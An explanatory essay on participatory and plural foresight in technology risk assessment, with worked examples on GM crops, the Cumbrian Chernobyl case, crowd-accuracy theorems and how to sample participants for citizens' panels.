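# Participatory and plural foresight for technology risk, and how to combine it with expert assessment

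## What participatory and plural foresight are

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, meant to inform present decisions rather than predict one outcome. Governments, parliaments and companies use it when a technology is so new that its effects are still uncertain. For a long time, nearly all the people who did this work were specialists. Participatory foresight includes non-specialists, who help develop or judge the futures. Plural foresight reports participants' differing views side by side, with the reasons for each, instead of forcing them into one result. An exercise can be participatory without being plural, and vice versa.

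Foresight began as part of technology assessment, the study of a technology's possible effects on society, usually done to advise a parliament or government. Many early experiments in participation dealt with genetically modified (GM) crops, which are the example used here.

### Forecasting, risk assessment and foresight

Suppose a government must decide whether farmers may grow an oilseed rape that tolerates a weedkiller. (The figures and storylines that follow are hypothetical.)

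Forecasting gives one probability to one event. A forecaster might estimate a 30 per cent chance that the crop will cover a tenth of the country's arable land within ten years. The event has to be precise enough for anyone to check later whether it happened. That precision makes it possible to score forecasters, but it also means the forecasting question leaves out most of the government's worries.

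Risk assessment starts with a list of possible harms, such as pollen carrying the tolerance gene into wild plants, a new protein causing allergies, or birds losing the weeds they feed on. The assessor estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and often multiplies the two. If contamination of organic farms has a yearly probability of 2 per cent and would cost £50 million, the expected loss is £1 million a year. A 0.002 per cent yearly chance of losing £50 billion gives the same expected loss, so a careful assessor reports the probability and the severity as well as their product. An expert assessment consists of such estimates from specialists, with their reasons.

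A foresight team would ask what the government should do now, without knowing which way events will go. It might write three scenarios, short and plausible accounts of what could happen. In one, weeds acquire the tolerance and farmers go back to older and harsher sprays. In another, a single company sells most of the country both its seed and its weedkiller, and the public argument turns to prices and patents. In the third, breeders obtain the same trait by conventional crossing and hardly anyone wants the GM variety. None of the three has to come true for the exercise to be useful. The team looks for decisions that would make sense in all of them, such as a licence that expires after five years.

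Usage is less tidy than these definitions, so what a study produced is a better guide to its type than its title. Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight*, a history of the field, write that prediction dominated between the 1950s and the 1970s and that the first work on multiple futures appeared in the 1960s, but they add that in many regions people never separated the words "forecasting" and "foresight". Some methods also have features of both. National foresight programmes relied heavily on the Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Critics called the method predictive because a main question in such surveys is when a development will arrive.

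### Four states of knowledge

Which approach fits depends on how much the assessors know. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, set out a scheme for choosing one, starting from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. The scheme is based on whether assessors can confidently define the possible outcomes and whether they can confidently assign probabilities to them.

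| State | Outcomes | Probabilities | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Clear | Clear | Risk assessment, statistics of past cases |
| Uncertainty | Clear | Not clear | Scenarios, ranges, tests of how far the answer depends on assumptions |
| Ambiguity | In dispute | May be clear | Multicriteria mapping, scenario workshops, deliberation |
| Ignorance | Not clear | Not clear | Search for blind spots, reversible choices, several technologies pursued at once |

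Risk in this strict sense covers road and airline safety, familiar diseases and consumer products in normal use. It might also cover the distance the oilseed rape's pollen travels in ordinary weather, since field trials can measure it. Stirling (2012) points out in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that even when risks can be calculated, somebody still has to choose which options to compare, how to weigh one harm against another, and how much protection is enough.

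Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes can still be listed, but the evidence does not support a single set of probabilities for them. Whether weeds will acquire the tolerance over twenty years of real farming could be such a case. Stirling advises keeping the optimistic and pessimistic readings separate, each with its assumptions, and then applying an explicit decision rule. One rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Another is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the result of the best choice in hindsight.

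Stirling's evidence that single answers mislead comes from energy, one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison. He compiled 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study could not have seen this disagreement.

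Dominic Roser argues that treating uncertainty as a separate state makes no practical difference, because some subjective probability is almost always available. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, published in the same journal issue as his paper, he holds that our decision rules should use weakly supported probabilities if they are the best we have. Stirling's objection is that different people's numbers do not add up to one objective value, not that people cannot produce them. The two claims are compatible up to a point, since a single decision-maker may well have to act on a best guess, while a committee that advises a whole country can publish its members' guesses separately. Roser's argument is a good reason to keep asking experts for probabilities, but a weaker reason to publish only the average.

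Ambiguity is disagreement about the outcomes themselves, and it can persist after they have occurred. Opponents of GM crops often mean something different by "harm" than a toxicologist does. Stirling lists threats to human health, ecosystems, indigenous food cultures and rural livelihoods, along with corporate control of intellectual property. The regulator's question matters as much, because "Is this crop safe?" and "Is this crop worse than what farmers spray now?" can lead to opposite verdicts from the same data. Framing is this choice of question, options, time span and kinds of harm. In multicriteria mapping, each participant scores the options using their own criteria and weights, which shows how much the ranking depends on framing.

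Stirling goes further, concluding from rational choice theory that a uniquely "science-based" decision under ambiguity is a contradiction in terms. The best-known result in that field is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no rule for merging individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Stirling's conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which rules out only a guaranteed answer. In a particular dispute, the participants' rankings may still agree well enough to settle the matter.

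Ignorance is when assessors do not know what they do not know. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, gives the hole in the ozone layer and BSE ("mad cow disease") as examples. In both cases, the mechanism of harm was itself a surprise, so assessors had no basis for calculating its probability. Assessors can still look for warning properties, such as whether a substance persists, spreads or builds up in living tissue. They can also ask how easily society could reverse a choice. For GM crops, this means looking at the alternatives that committing to one kind of seed would crowd out, such as conventional breeding guided by genetic markers.

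Most real decisions contain all four states at once, and Stirling offers the scheme as an aid to thought rather than a set of separate categories. A team can ask the scheme's two questions about each part of a problem. For the oilseed rape, it may find that how far pollen travels is a matter of risk and who controls the patents is a matter of ambiguity.

### Participation and plurality

"Participatory" describes who takes part in the foresight, and "plural" describes how the final report handles their disagreements. A study can contain several scenarios without being either. Cuhls and colleagues recall a 1973 study of waste in which a single author used their own assumptions to draw up three scenarios, and judged that the most likely future lay somewhere in between.

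A mixed panel under pressure to agree is participatory but not plural. The best-known format of this kind is the Danish consensus conference. *Public Participation in Technology Foresight* (Mejlgaard and Siune, 2002) describes a group of 12 to 15 lay participants, citizens without professional expertise in the technology or its risks, who question experts on a controversial technology and then reach a consensus position, which goes to policymakers and the public. If three of them still held a different idea of harm at the end, a minister who read only the agreed text would not find out. Stirling warns that organised public engagement that aims for a settled verdict can close down a debate as effectively as a narrow risk assessment.

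Expert advice can also be plural. The Bank of England committee that sets interest rates publishes its members' contrasting recommendations and explains why they differ. British scientists tried something similar in the 2003 official review of GM crop science. The review set out gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and gave GM technology "neither a red nor a green light". Stirling, who took part, reports that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side stood to lose everything. He also reports that the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and that nobody had repeated the experiment by 2010. Because he advocates the method, his account is better evidence that plural advice is feasible than that it improves decisions.

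Officials have doubted that plural advice is useful. In 1999, Stirling and colleagues used multicriteria mapping to chart how leading science advisers judged GM crops. Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, welcomed them. The results gave her more than a collection of opinions. Stirling asks for advice that is "conditional" as well as plural, meaning that each conclusion comes with the assumptions and values it depends on. Without these, a decision-maker learns little except that people disagree.

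Participatory foresight often has other aims, and some of them encourage agreement. Cuhls and colleagues describe citizens collectively shaping a preferable vision of the future, and gains in trust and commitment to joint action. A town that wants a shared plan may reasonably seek agreement, but an exercise meant to inform a decision about risk loses information by doing so.

### Where the methods came from

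The United States created the first permanent institution for technology assessment. Members of Congress had complained that they depended on the executive branch for technical advice, and one of them, Chuck Mosher, said in 1972 that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to give it early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms. The public's formal role in the Office was limited to ten seats on an advisory council, for people eminent in science or engineering or otherwise qualified by experience or public contributions. Congress ended the Office's funding in 1995 but never repealed the statute. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), counts about 750 publications up to that point and lists too little public input among critics'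 complaints.

A different tradition began outside government in the early 1960s, when the writer Robert Jungk started experimenting with what he called future workshops. He thought that industry, the state and the military employed experts to design futures convenient to themselves, while the people most affected had hardly any influence. *Future Workshops*, from the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, explains that participants criticise the present situation, imagine what they would want if nothing constrained them, and then work out steps towards it. Jungk and Norbert Müllert published the method as a book in 1981. Citizens' groups and town planners kept using it through the 1980s, while technology foresight as a whole declined.

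The consensus conference began as a procedure for experts (Hendriks 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*). *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* (2001) traces it to 1976, when rising health costs alarmed the US Congress and the National Institutes of Health responded with "consensus development conferences" to judge the safety and efficacy of new medical technologies. In the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament and encouraged debate, adapted the procedure by putting lay citizens at the centre, while keeping the aim of consensus. The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. One explanation for this choice, offered by Marris and Joly, is that the new genetics raised ethical and social questions suited to public deliberation. The technology was also still at an early stage.

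Other countries copied the model. Times Higher Education reported that sixteen lay people met in London in November 1994 to question experts on plant biotechnology, using the Danish method. By 1998 there were enough examples of participatory technology assessment for a European research project to compare its use in six countries, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *EUROPTA Project* page. In *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad*, Hennen and Nierling see two impulses in this history, one towards expert analysis and one towards public deliberation. Expert analysis was stronger in the American office, and the push for public deliberation helped lead to a series of European institutes in the 1980s and 1990s. By the mid-2010s the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) had 13 full members. Its topics now extend beyond crops, and its list of new projects includes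 a German one on the potential and risks of AI agents.

Political support for these bodies has been fragile. The Danish Board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, before the government withdrew its support. Participedia calls this a dissolution, but Hennen and Nierling write, more exactly, that the Board became a private non-profit foundation. The Flemish parliament's institute closed altogether. Its former director said that independence also means nobody defends you when you are in trouble.

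Foresight took up participation later than technology assessment did. It gained momentum in the 1990s, and soon afterwards the German government programme FUTUR tried to build its agenda from workshops with varied groups. In 2002, Mejlgaard and Siune proposed that lay panels cross-examine the expert panels of national foresight exercises. They expected the main obstacle to be reluctance among scientists, industrialists and policymakers.

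### The tasks in an exercise

Guides differ on where to begin. GO-Science's *Participatory Futures* (2021), a British government post that passes on advice from the innovation agency Nesta, starts with the problem to solve and then looks for a senior official who will back the work. Cuhls and colleagues put an analysis of stakeholders first, including "silent" ones and those who do not exist yet, such as future generations. In practice a team needs a provisional question before it can tell who has a stake in it, and should expect those people to change the question. The work then runs in this order:

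1. Set a provisional question, name the decision it should inform, and decide what people outside the expert group could add.
2. Choose the participants, with particular care for marginalised groups, who have little power over a technology's design or regulation and are often exposed to more of its harm.
3. Produce several possible futures with them.
4. Deliberate on those futures and compare the options, recording disagreements and the reasons for them.
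5. Obtain expert assessments of how likely and how severe the harms are.
6. Combine the participants' judgements with the expert assessments, keeping visible which conclusions rest on evidence and which on values.
7. Take the result to the people who will make the decision, and ask them to answer it in public.
8. Judge whether the exercise worked, against criteria written down at the start.

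## What people outside the expert group can add to a risk assessment

The organiser of an exercise has to decide what participation is for before inviting anyone. Around 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for involving the public in decisions about environmental risk. The first is that lay people's judgements about risk can be as sound as those of experts, and sometimes sounder, because lay people notice problems that experts miss. The second is that rule by technical experts conflicts with democratic ideals, so people who will live with a risk should have a say in it even if the analysis gets no better. The third is that a decision people helped make looks more legitimate to them and is more likely to last. Academic texts call these the substantive, normative and instrumental reasons.

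Stirling points out in *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (2008) that the three aims have contrasting implications for an assessment. For a decision on weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape, an organiser seeking knowledge would invite spray contractors, beekeepers and organic seed growers before the experts had settled their list of harms. An organiser who cares about democratic right would choose participants by lot from the whole population, because a beekeeper has no greater claim to decide than a bus driver. An organiser seeking acceptance would invite the farmers' unions, seed companies and campaign groups that could take the decision to court.

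The reasons also call for different measures of success. The last column below lists tests that *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) collects from earlier work.

| Reason | Whom to invite | What they need | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | People with relevant experience that the assessors lack | Early access to the question, the data and the models | The decision draws on more information |
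| Democratic right | A cross-section of the people affected | Time, balanced information and a share in the decision | The decision has more democratic legitimacy |
| Acceptance | Groups whose opposition could stop the decision | Some control over what happens afterwards | People accept the decision in practice |

No standard method serves all three equally well. Fiorino examined five: public hearings, ballot initiatives, opinion surveys, negotiated rule making and citizens' review panels. An opinion survey gives every respondent the same weight, but respondents cannot correct a badly chosen question. Negotiated rule making, in which an agency drafts a regulation together with the interested parties, suits groups that have lawyers and leaves out nearly everyone else.

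Fiorino leaned towards the argument that citizens have a democratic right to take part. *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) describes his ideal, in which citizens take part directly, as amateurs, instead of through interest groups. They talk face to face over time, on some basis of equality with officials and experts, and share in making the decision. He expected that few real procedures would meet all of these conditions.

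His evidence on acceptance comes from efforts to site hazardous waste facilities. In a survey of five Massachusetts towns, offers of compensation had almost no effect on residents' willingness to accept a facility. The proposal that changed the most minds would have let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections. A survey in Wyoming also found that compensation persuaded people less than good information and a chance to take part in decisions. Surveys measure what people say about a proposal, which may differ from what they do when a facility arrives. Still, both results suggest that acceptance depends on real control, so an organiser who offers only a hearing should not expect much acceptance.

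Acceptance is also a risky goal to promise a sponsor. If participants discover a serious hazard, opposition ought to grow, and a useful exercise would then count as a failure.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known case for including people outside the expert group because of what they know is in Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which draws on interviews with hill farmers in northern England. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the Cumbrian fells. Scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. It expected the ban to last three weeks, but in July extended it indefinitely.

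The three-week forecast was calculated correctly, but it wrongly assumed that the grass would stay clean. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that tests in May had found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram of Cumbrian lamb, against an official limit of 1,000, and that a lamb excretes about half of its caesium every 12 days. On clean grass, such a lamb would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 becquerels per kilogram after three. The scientists' model was based on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. In the acid peat of the uplands, caesium remains mobile, so it kept passing from the soil into the grass and from the grass into the lambs. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom, and the last of them ended in June 2012, after 26 years.

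The farmers knew better than the officials on some practical matters. Researchers spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in to test whether the mineral would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that these sheep were used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers went ahead but later quietly abandoned the work for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but valley grass is so scarce in the hills that the sheep would have reduced it to "a desert in days", as one farmer put it.

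The farmers also asked a good scientific question. They wanted to see caesium readings taken on the high fells before the accident, to check the ministry's assurance that there had been no significant contamination. The ministry sent them data from after Chernobyl, and then older readings from the coast. According to Nisbet, nobody had ever taken measurements in the uplands.

Wynne's case supports lay advice on what to do more strongly than it supports lay forecasting. The most serious mistake was about soil chemistry, and it became clear over the next two years because contamination stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but that a physics-minded culture dominated the official advisory system. If they were right, a better mix of scientists would have improved the forecast more than a panel of farmers would have, though the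 farmers would have improved the government's response.

The farmers had weaker grounds for their views about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the nearby coast, which had a reactor fire in 1957 and kept much about it secret. The scientists checked the source by comparing two isotopes. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of 137 to 134 rises as the material ages. The ratio was about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material, and on this basis the scientists firmly ruled out Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had therefore been partly right, although they had reasoned largely from the authorities' past behaviour, which was a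 good reason to check the official claim but could not show where the caesium came from.

Farmers and scientists did slowly learn to work together. The farmers helped monitoring teams measure their sheep and came to trust researchers at a local institute who were open about uncertainty. In 1997, radiation scientists discussed alternatives to the controls with farmers, conservation bodies and others, including clean feed and a slow-release dose of Prussian blue, a compound that reduces the caesium a sheep absorbs. The talks ruled out many options because they cost too much, threatened sensitive land or would have spoiled the meat's organic image. The restrictions ended only after experts reassessed the danger, replacing the fixed limit on caesium in meat with an estimate of the dose to people who ate it. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, below the reference level of 1. Nisbet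 co-wrote the study of the 1997 talks and has some interest in presenting them favourably, but even in her account the dialogue mostly ruled out bad options, and the new dose estimates made a better one possible.

### Which outsiders have relevant expertise

Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), re-examine the Cumbrian case and reach a narrower conclusion than "involve the public". They distinguish two kinds of expertise. Someone with contributory expertise can add to the work of a field, while someone with interactive expertise (later writers usually say "interactional") can hold an informed conversation with its specialists but can't do the work. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep, without formal credentials. Neither side had anyone who could talk to both farmers and radiochemists in their own terms, and who might have got the warning about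 fences through in time.

Collins and Evans also separate expertise from political rights. A shopkeeper who lives in Cumbria is entitled to a say in how the government treats the area, but learns nothing about caesium by living there. Their approach therefore leads to more public involvement in some cases and less in others.

So an organiser who wants to include people for their knowledge can ask what each person has done or seen that bears on the question and that the assessors have not. A contractor who has sprayed herbicide-tolerant weeds for ten years has such experience, but most randomly chosen citizens do not. Somebody has to make that judgement, though, and in 1986 it would have been the same officials who ignored the farmers. An open call for evidence, with a duty to respond to what comes in, would be safer than letting the experts choose whom to invite.

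The test also treats the question as settled, but lay people may object to it. In *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis* (1989), Fiorino considers why people worry more about a hazardous waste site in their neighbourhood than about radon, a radioactive gas, in their homes, although radon is the greater danger. He attributes this to their use of other criteria, such as whether a risk will disrupt the life of a community, rather than to irrationality. Although residents who argue this way give the experts no reason to revise their radon figures, they do give them reason to doubt that the assessment should count only expected deaths.

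### When a varied group gives a better answer

A more general argument for the knowledge reason is mathematical. Suppose three people estimate how many of a district's 100 farms will have weedkiller-tolerant weeds in ten years. They guess 10, 16 and 40, so the crowd's guess, which is their average, is 22. The true number turns out to be 20.

The social scientist Scott Page calls the relevant result the diversity prediction theorem:

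crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The individual errors are 10, 4 and 20, and their squares (100, 16 and 400) average 172. The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean of 22, or (144 + 36 + 324) / 3 = 168. The crowd's squared error is therefore 172 − 168 = 4, which matches its miss of 2. The crowd did better than its best member, whose squared error was 16.

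The proof splits each person's error into the difference between their guess and the crowd's average guess, and the crowd's own error. Squaring the sum of these two parts and averaging over everyone cancels the cross terms, because differences from an average add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance of the guesses plus the crowd's squared error. Since a variance cannot be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members.

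It is tempting to conclude that adding varied people always helps. The equation holds for any set of numbers, however foolish, so it cannot contain that advice. A new member changes both terms on the right-hand side:

| Guesses | Crowd's guess | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 16, 40 | 22 | 172 | 168 | 4 |
| 10, 16, 40, 60 | 31.5 | 529 | 396.75 | 132.25 |
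| 10, 16, 40, 12 | 19.5 | 145 | 144.75 | 0.25 |

Adding the person who guesses 60 more than doubles the variance and makes the crowd's average much less accurate, while adding the person who guesses 12 lowers the variance and makes the average nearly perfect. In this example, any fourth guess between 6 and 22 would bring the average closer to the truth. A newcomer is useful when their errors offset the errors that the group already shares. Scientists who all relied on the clay-soil model had such a shared error, and averaging their forecasts would not have removed it. Nobody knows the direction of a shared error in advance, so the best available sign that a newcomer will help is that their information comes from a different source.

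Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made a bolder claim about groups that solve problems rather than guess numbers. In their computer model, solvers look for a high point on a ring of 2,000 points with random heights. Each solver has a few step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of its steps helps. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher point. On average, a group of randomly chosen solvers found higher points than a group of the best individual performers. The best performers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

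Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect. It requires that no solver always finds the best solution, that for any worse solution some solver in the pool can find an improvement, and that the group is large enough and is drawn from a much larger pool.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. The pool in the proof is so large that the "best" group consists of copies of a single solver, which all get stuck in the same places. The random group, by assumption, ends up including someone who can move on wherever the others get stuck. She also argued that the simulation shows that randomness is useful in a search, but is no evidence about diversity among people.

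Thompson's criticism means the theorem cannot serve as a general proof that diverse groups beat able ones. The criticism does not refute the more modest idea that people with the same training may get stuck at the same point, as the clay-soil modellers did. Hong and Page's model is also hard to apply to foresight because its solvers all agree on which of two solutions is better. People assessing GM crops often disagree about this, because one is measuring yields and another the independence of small farms. Measured records of accuracy, where they exist, are better evidence about forecasters than either theorem.

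### Whose values an assessment uses

The democratic reason for including lay people rests on the value judgements inside a risk assessment, which can decide its result, so it holds whether or not lay people are right about the facts. Suppose one catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of killing a billion people, and another has a 0.01 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the expected deaths are 10 million and 800,000, so the first looks worse. Counting the people who would never be born after extinction reverses the ranking, even though the probabilities stay the same. One low estimate puts the future population of an Earth-bound humanity at 10^16, which makes the expected loss from the second catastrophe a trillion lives.

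Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and global catastrophe, has made this kind of choice on everyone's behalf. Both worked at the field's main centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, when they circulated a first version in 2021. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism (the more happy lives, the better), transhumanism (there is value in humans becoming something beyond human) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future should often decide what we do now).

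These values enter the assessment through the definition of the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". Under his typology, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it died in a nuclear war, but also if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put these two outcomes in the same category.

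Cremer and Kemp are probably right, but their evidence is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of them men. Neither survey covered the general public, and they call for more research on what the world's population wants from the far future.

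Their remedy is to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having, and to put the field's policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens. They give three reasons for including citizens. First, the future of humanity is a communal project, so excluding people from it needs a compelling justification. Second, diverse groups make better judgements, a claim they base on Hong and Page. Third, citizens restrain extreme measures, since few would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future civilisation.

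The argument from Hong and Page is the weakest of these. Cremer and Kemp cite it as evidence of greater accuracy, but the simulated problem solvers make no predictions and search for a solution that all of them can recognise. There is better, though indirect, evidence that participation acts as a brake, since democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. Those findings concern whole political systems, with elections and opposition parties, and may not apply to an assembly that meets for a few weekends.

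Critics replied that a small field does not need representative values. They argued that when people who care unusually strongly about the far future lead work on extinction, and others lead work on the problems they care about most, such as poverty or disease, each group achieves more by its own standards and everyone can gain from the specialisation. Some critics added that assemblies of living citizens are also unrepresentative, since they do not include future generations.

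Specialisation is a good defence of unusual research priorities, because if hardly anyone else will study a neglected danger, it makes no sense to stop the few who want to just because they are not typical. It is a weaker defence of recommendations that would bind everybody, such as Bostrom's suggestion that worldwide real-time surveillance might be necessary to stop a sufficiently dangerous invention. The critics answer that democratic governments consult many interests before they act, so a view that dominates a research field will not automatically dominate policy. Cremer and Kemp think the field influences policy more directly, and point to a report by the UN Secretary-General that adopted its ideas and a think tank that passes its advice to the British government. This part of the dispute is a factual one about how many other views officials hear before they decide.

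Representativeness also does not show that a group's judgments are accurate, as Cremer and Kemp accept. A representative sample of the British public in 1986 would not have known how caesium behaves in peat. But the public's views carry weight in deciding how much hardship for hill farmers was worth a small reduction in risk to people who eat lamb, because the public bears the costs and the risks, and soil chemists could not have worked out the answer from their expertise.

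In 2023, a workshop in the same field produced a broader appeal, the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). It calls for more variety in methods, ethical views and backgrounds, and for respect towards people outside the groups usually considered expert. Futerman and colleagues argue that evidence about most of these risks is too sparse to justify a single approach, so the field should pursue several. They also expect disagreement to produce new ideas, and broad coalitions to make political action easier. The 18 signatories, who include Bostrom's Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, acknowledge that pluralism would bring more conflict, slower agreement on priorities, and some loss of power for those who now have most of it. They want many people, rather than a few funders, to decide which approaches receive support.

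The replies beneath the online version were often hostile, but the most useful commenters asked which differences the signatories meant. One critic observed that "differences are a strength", taken literally, would favour recruiting homophobes and people who want China to invade Taiwan. Futerman agreed that he did not want racists or homophobes in the field, and said that a more varied community would have to negotiate its own limits. Another commenter warned that even among the dissenters, confident and well-organised groups crowd out quieter ones. A further objection was that a commitment to democratic control would conflict with a commitment to peer-reviewed evidence if most people rejected climate science. Futerman admitted that he had not resolved this conflict.

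Cremer and Kemp propose separating estimates from value judgements. This removes part of the problem, because a majority can then decide how much to spend on preventing warming without voting on how fast the planet warms. It is harder to say which differences matter for a whole field than for a single exercise. A team assessing the oilseed rape can write down that none of its members has ever had to control herbicide-tolerant weeds and that none buys seed on a small farm's budget, and then look first for people with that experience.

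## Choosing participants and involving marginalised groups

Once a team has written down which experience it lacks, it has to find people who have that experience and are willing to share it. For the oilseed rape, they might include the seasonal workers who mix and spray the weedkiller. These workers would have more contact with it than anyone else and almost no say in which products the government licenses. Some would be migrants who are not on the electoral register, and many would lose a day's wages by coming to a workshop. The way the team recruits will largely determine whether it hears from them.

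### Five ways to recruit

| Method | Good for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | Knowledge that the organiser did not know existed | People without time, confidence or the right contacts |
| Invitations to stakeholders | Specific experience, and the consent of bodies with rights or power | Affected people whom no organisation represents |
| Random selection with quotas | A cross-section of the public's values | Small groups, and people who ignore official letters |
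| Deliberate over-representation | Hearing several members of a small group | Nobody in particular, but the panel no longer mirrors the population |
| Separate meeting before a mixed one | Views that people would not voice in front of those with more power | Challenges from outsiders, until the mixed meeting |

Random selection usually has two stages. The organiser sends invitations to a large random sample of addresses, then draws a panel from those who accept, using quotas to match the population on features such as age, sex, region and education. The result is a mini-public, a small group that learns about an issue, deliberates and reports. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites an OECD database with 733 such processes up to October 2023. The lottery stops organisers from choosing people they already agree with. However, people still decide whether to accept, and quotas correct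 only for the features they cover.

Separate meetings help participants speak freely, which no sampling method can ensure. A spray worker may get a seat and then say nothing about leaking equipment because the farmer who employs him is sitting opposite. *Theoretical models for an intersectional and inclusive citizens' assembly* (Roy and Greaves, 2024) proposes dedicated spaces where members of marginalised groups can work out their views without pressure from the dominant account. However, people who agree with one another may become more certain without learning anything new. In a mixed meeting afterwards, the other participants must hear the group's conclusions and can question them.

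The methods work well together because they serve different purposes. For the oilseed rape, an open call could collect evidence about weeds and sprays while a mini-public considers how much risk is acceptable. The spray workers could meet on their own first, then take several seats on the panel.

### How often a random panel misses a small group

Suppose that spray workers make up 2 per cent of the population and that the organiser fills a panel of 40 purely by lot. Each seat has a 98 per cent chance of going to somebody else. The chance that no spray worker gets a seat is therefore 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 45 per cent. The probability of exactly k spray workers is

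C(40, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of 40. For one worker there are 40 possible seats, which gives 40 × 0.02 × 0.98^39, or about 36 per cent.

| Spray workers on the panel | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| One | 36% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three or more | 5% |

About four draws in five would produce a panel with at most one spray worker. A panel would need 149 members for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and 313 for the same chance of including at least three. The European Union's citizens' panels are about the smaller size. According to Mehr Demokratie's *EU citizens' assemblies*, 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states began discussing preparedness in March 2026. Few organisers can afford a panel of that size, and hardly any could afford one with 313 members.

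The real chance of a panel with no spray workers is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that they accept invitations as readily as everyone else. If they accept half as often, the chance rises from 45 to 67 per cent. Subgroups are even more likely to be left out. If a fifth of spray workers are women, a panel of 40 has an 85 per cent chance of including no woman who sprays, even when everyone accepts equally often.

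A proportional quota does not help much, since 2 per cent of 40 seats is 0.8 of a seat. Rounding up guarantees one spray worker, but the other 39 panel members will treat that person as speaking for all spray workers. Suppose 70 per cent of these workers want stricter rules on spraying and 30 per cent fear losing their jobs under such rules. One worker drawn at random has only a 30 per cent chance of holding the minority view. With six workers, there is an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^6) that at least one holds it, in which case the rest of the panel can see that spray workers disagree.

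However, giving spray workers six of the 40 seats distorts any vote. If all six and 15 of the other 34 members oppose the licence, the panel rejects it by 21 to 19. To correct for this, the organiser can weight each group's rate of opposition by its share of the population. Estimated opposition is then 0.02 × 100 per cent + 0.98 × 44.1 per cent = 45 per cent, which is not a majority.

Reweighting cannot undo the workers' influence on the discussion, but that influence is the reason for inviting them. Roy and Greaves warn that changing the usual sampling model raises questions of legitimacy. The organiser can reduce this risk by publishing the workers' views separately, with their reasons, and by not presenting the raw vote as the country's opinion.

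### What surveys have found about attitudes to AI

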